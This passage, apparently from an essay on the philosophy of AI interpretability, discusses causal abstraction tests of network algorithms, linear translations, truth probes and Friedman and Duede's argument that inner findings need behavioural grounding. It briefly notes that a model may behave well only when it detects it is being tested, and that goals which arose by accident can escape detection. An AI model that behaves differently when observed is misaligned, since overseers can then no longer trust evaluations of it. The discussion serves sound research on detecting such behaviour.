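Both original runs end in "no", but the mixed run ends in "yes". The algorithm predicts this, because it now has "shapes differ" and "faces differ". If the copied units had carried the final answer instead, the mixed run would have given "no". That would happen in another circuit Geiger and colleagues describe, where one part computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs and the output copies it. The two circuits agree on all sixteen inputs, so no behavioural test of the original task could tell them apart.

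In earlier work, Geiger and others applied this test to a network that had learned the puzzle by ordinary training. They found no groups of individual units that matched the steps of the algorithm, but they did find a match in combinations of units, such as the sum and the difference of two activations. Ramsey and colleagues had argued from a lack of separate parts, but this result shows how a network can have separately adjustable variables that nobody would find by inspecting its units one at a time.

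Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under fairly mild conditions, if any translation is allowed, every large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. The freedom to choose combinations therefore raises much the same problem as the utility function that makes any spam filter rational, except that here the researcher puts the whole algorithm into the translation.

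Many researchers therefore allow only linear translations, which are weighted sums of activations. That rule may be too strict, since some small networks store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear translation captures. Geiger and colleagues would still call the contrived cases implementation, because a researcher can use the translation to control the network, but they deny that such cases explain much. A good account should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and they cite evidence that some accounts do. Huang and colleagues located the variables a model used for a task, which helped them predict whether the model would get unfamiliar versions right. One task was to judge whether a price lay between two numbers, and the unfamiliar versions could give the price in Turkish lira.

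Evidence from inside a network supports a claim about its function mainly by giving us a reason to expect particular answers on inputs we haven't tested. If we had tested every input, as we can with the sixteen versions of the puzzle, we would already know the function, and finding the algorithm would not change it. But nobody can test every photograph or every text. If researchers had found that the wolf classifier's answer depended on units that detected a light background, they could have predicted that it would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf before showing it one.

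A description at Marr's computational level includes why a computation suits its task. Evidence from inside the network can't establish this by itself, because whether comparing two pairs is the right computation depends on the puzzle the experimenter has set.

### Do inner findings need behaviour to ground them?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think researchers who look for beliefs inside language models are mostly looking in the wrong place. These researchers usually list features of a belief, such as being generally true, fitting with other beliefs and guiding behaviour, then search for an inner state that has them. Friedman and Duede object that states other than beliefs can have the same features.

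The main example of a state that can be mistaken for belief is acceptance. For the purposes of a trial, a barrister may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. In the courtroom, this acceptance guides what the barrister says much as a belief would. To tell the two apart, we have to change the situation, because a belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while an acceptance depends on what is at stake. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones can't distinguish belief from acceptance.

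A probe trained to detect truth may be detecting something else. One early truth probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed when the statements contained "not". Friedman and Duede add that a probe might respond to what experts widely believe, since those beliefs are nearly always true in the training examples. The choice of labels matters in Othello too, where probes for "my piece" and "your piece" give very different results from probes for "black" and "white".

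They compare this to neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2017. Some fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field around their bodies. Researchers had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals applied to the whole body. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that whole-body signals come mostly from other fish, and that prey affects a small patch of skin. When they applied signals to small patches, they found a filtering mechanism they had missed. Marr had similarly argued that studying only feathers won't explain how birds fly.

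Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with what models do across many settings, varying the prompt, the tools available, the earlier conversation and the training. They ask for severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false.

The best reply is to accept most of this and point out that behavioural evidence has a similar gap. Friedman and Duede concede that results from one setting may not hold in another, and that a model may act differently when it detects that it is being observed. A test isn't severe if the model can recognise it and behave well only while being tested. Evidence from inside the network can help with both problems by showing whether the model reaches its answer in the same way in the test as elsewhere, and whether a new case engages the same variables as the old ones.

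Evidence from inside the network can also help distinguish belief from acceptance. Suppose a probe has found a state that seems to represent a bridge as safe, and that changing this state changes the model's advice about crossing. The researchers could then raise the stakes without adding any evidence, by telling the model that a school bus is about to cross. If the model now advises against crossing, they can't tell from its behaviour alone whether it has stopped treating the bridge as safe or has only become more cautious. If the state stays the same, caution is the better explanation, and the state looks like a belief. If the state changes with the stakes, it looks more like acceptance. The experiment needs both the probe and the change of situation that Friedman and Duede recommend.

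Researchers can strengthen the case that a network has a particular belief by finding an internal state that carries the right information, affects many different answers and responds to evidence. They can weaken the case by showing, for example, that each answer comes from a separate memorised reply. Failing to find such a state is weaker evidence against the belief, because the researchers may have tried the wrong combinations of units and because Dennett never required one.

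Desires are harder to find this way. Othello researchers could train their probes because they could check the board, but a probe for goals needs examples where the network's goal is already known. Researchers could create such examples by training models towards known goals, as Højmark and colleagues did to check their method. But a probe that worked on those models might still miss a goal that arose by accident, like running to the right in CoinRun.
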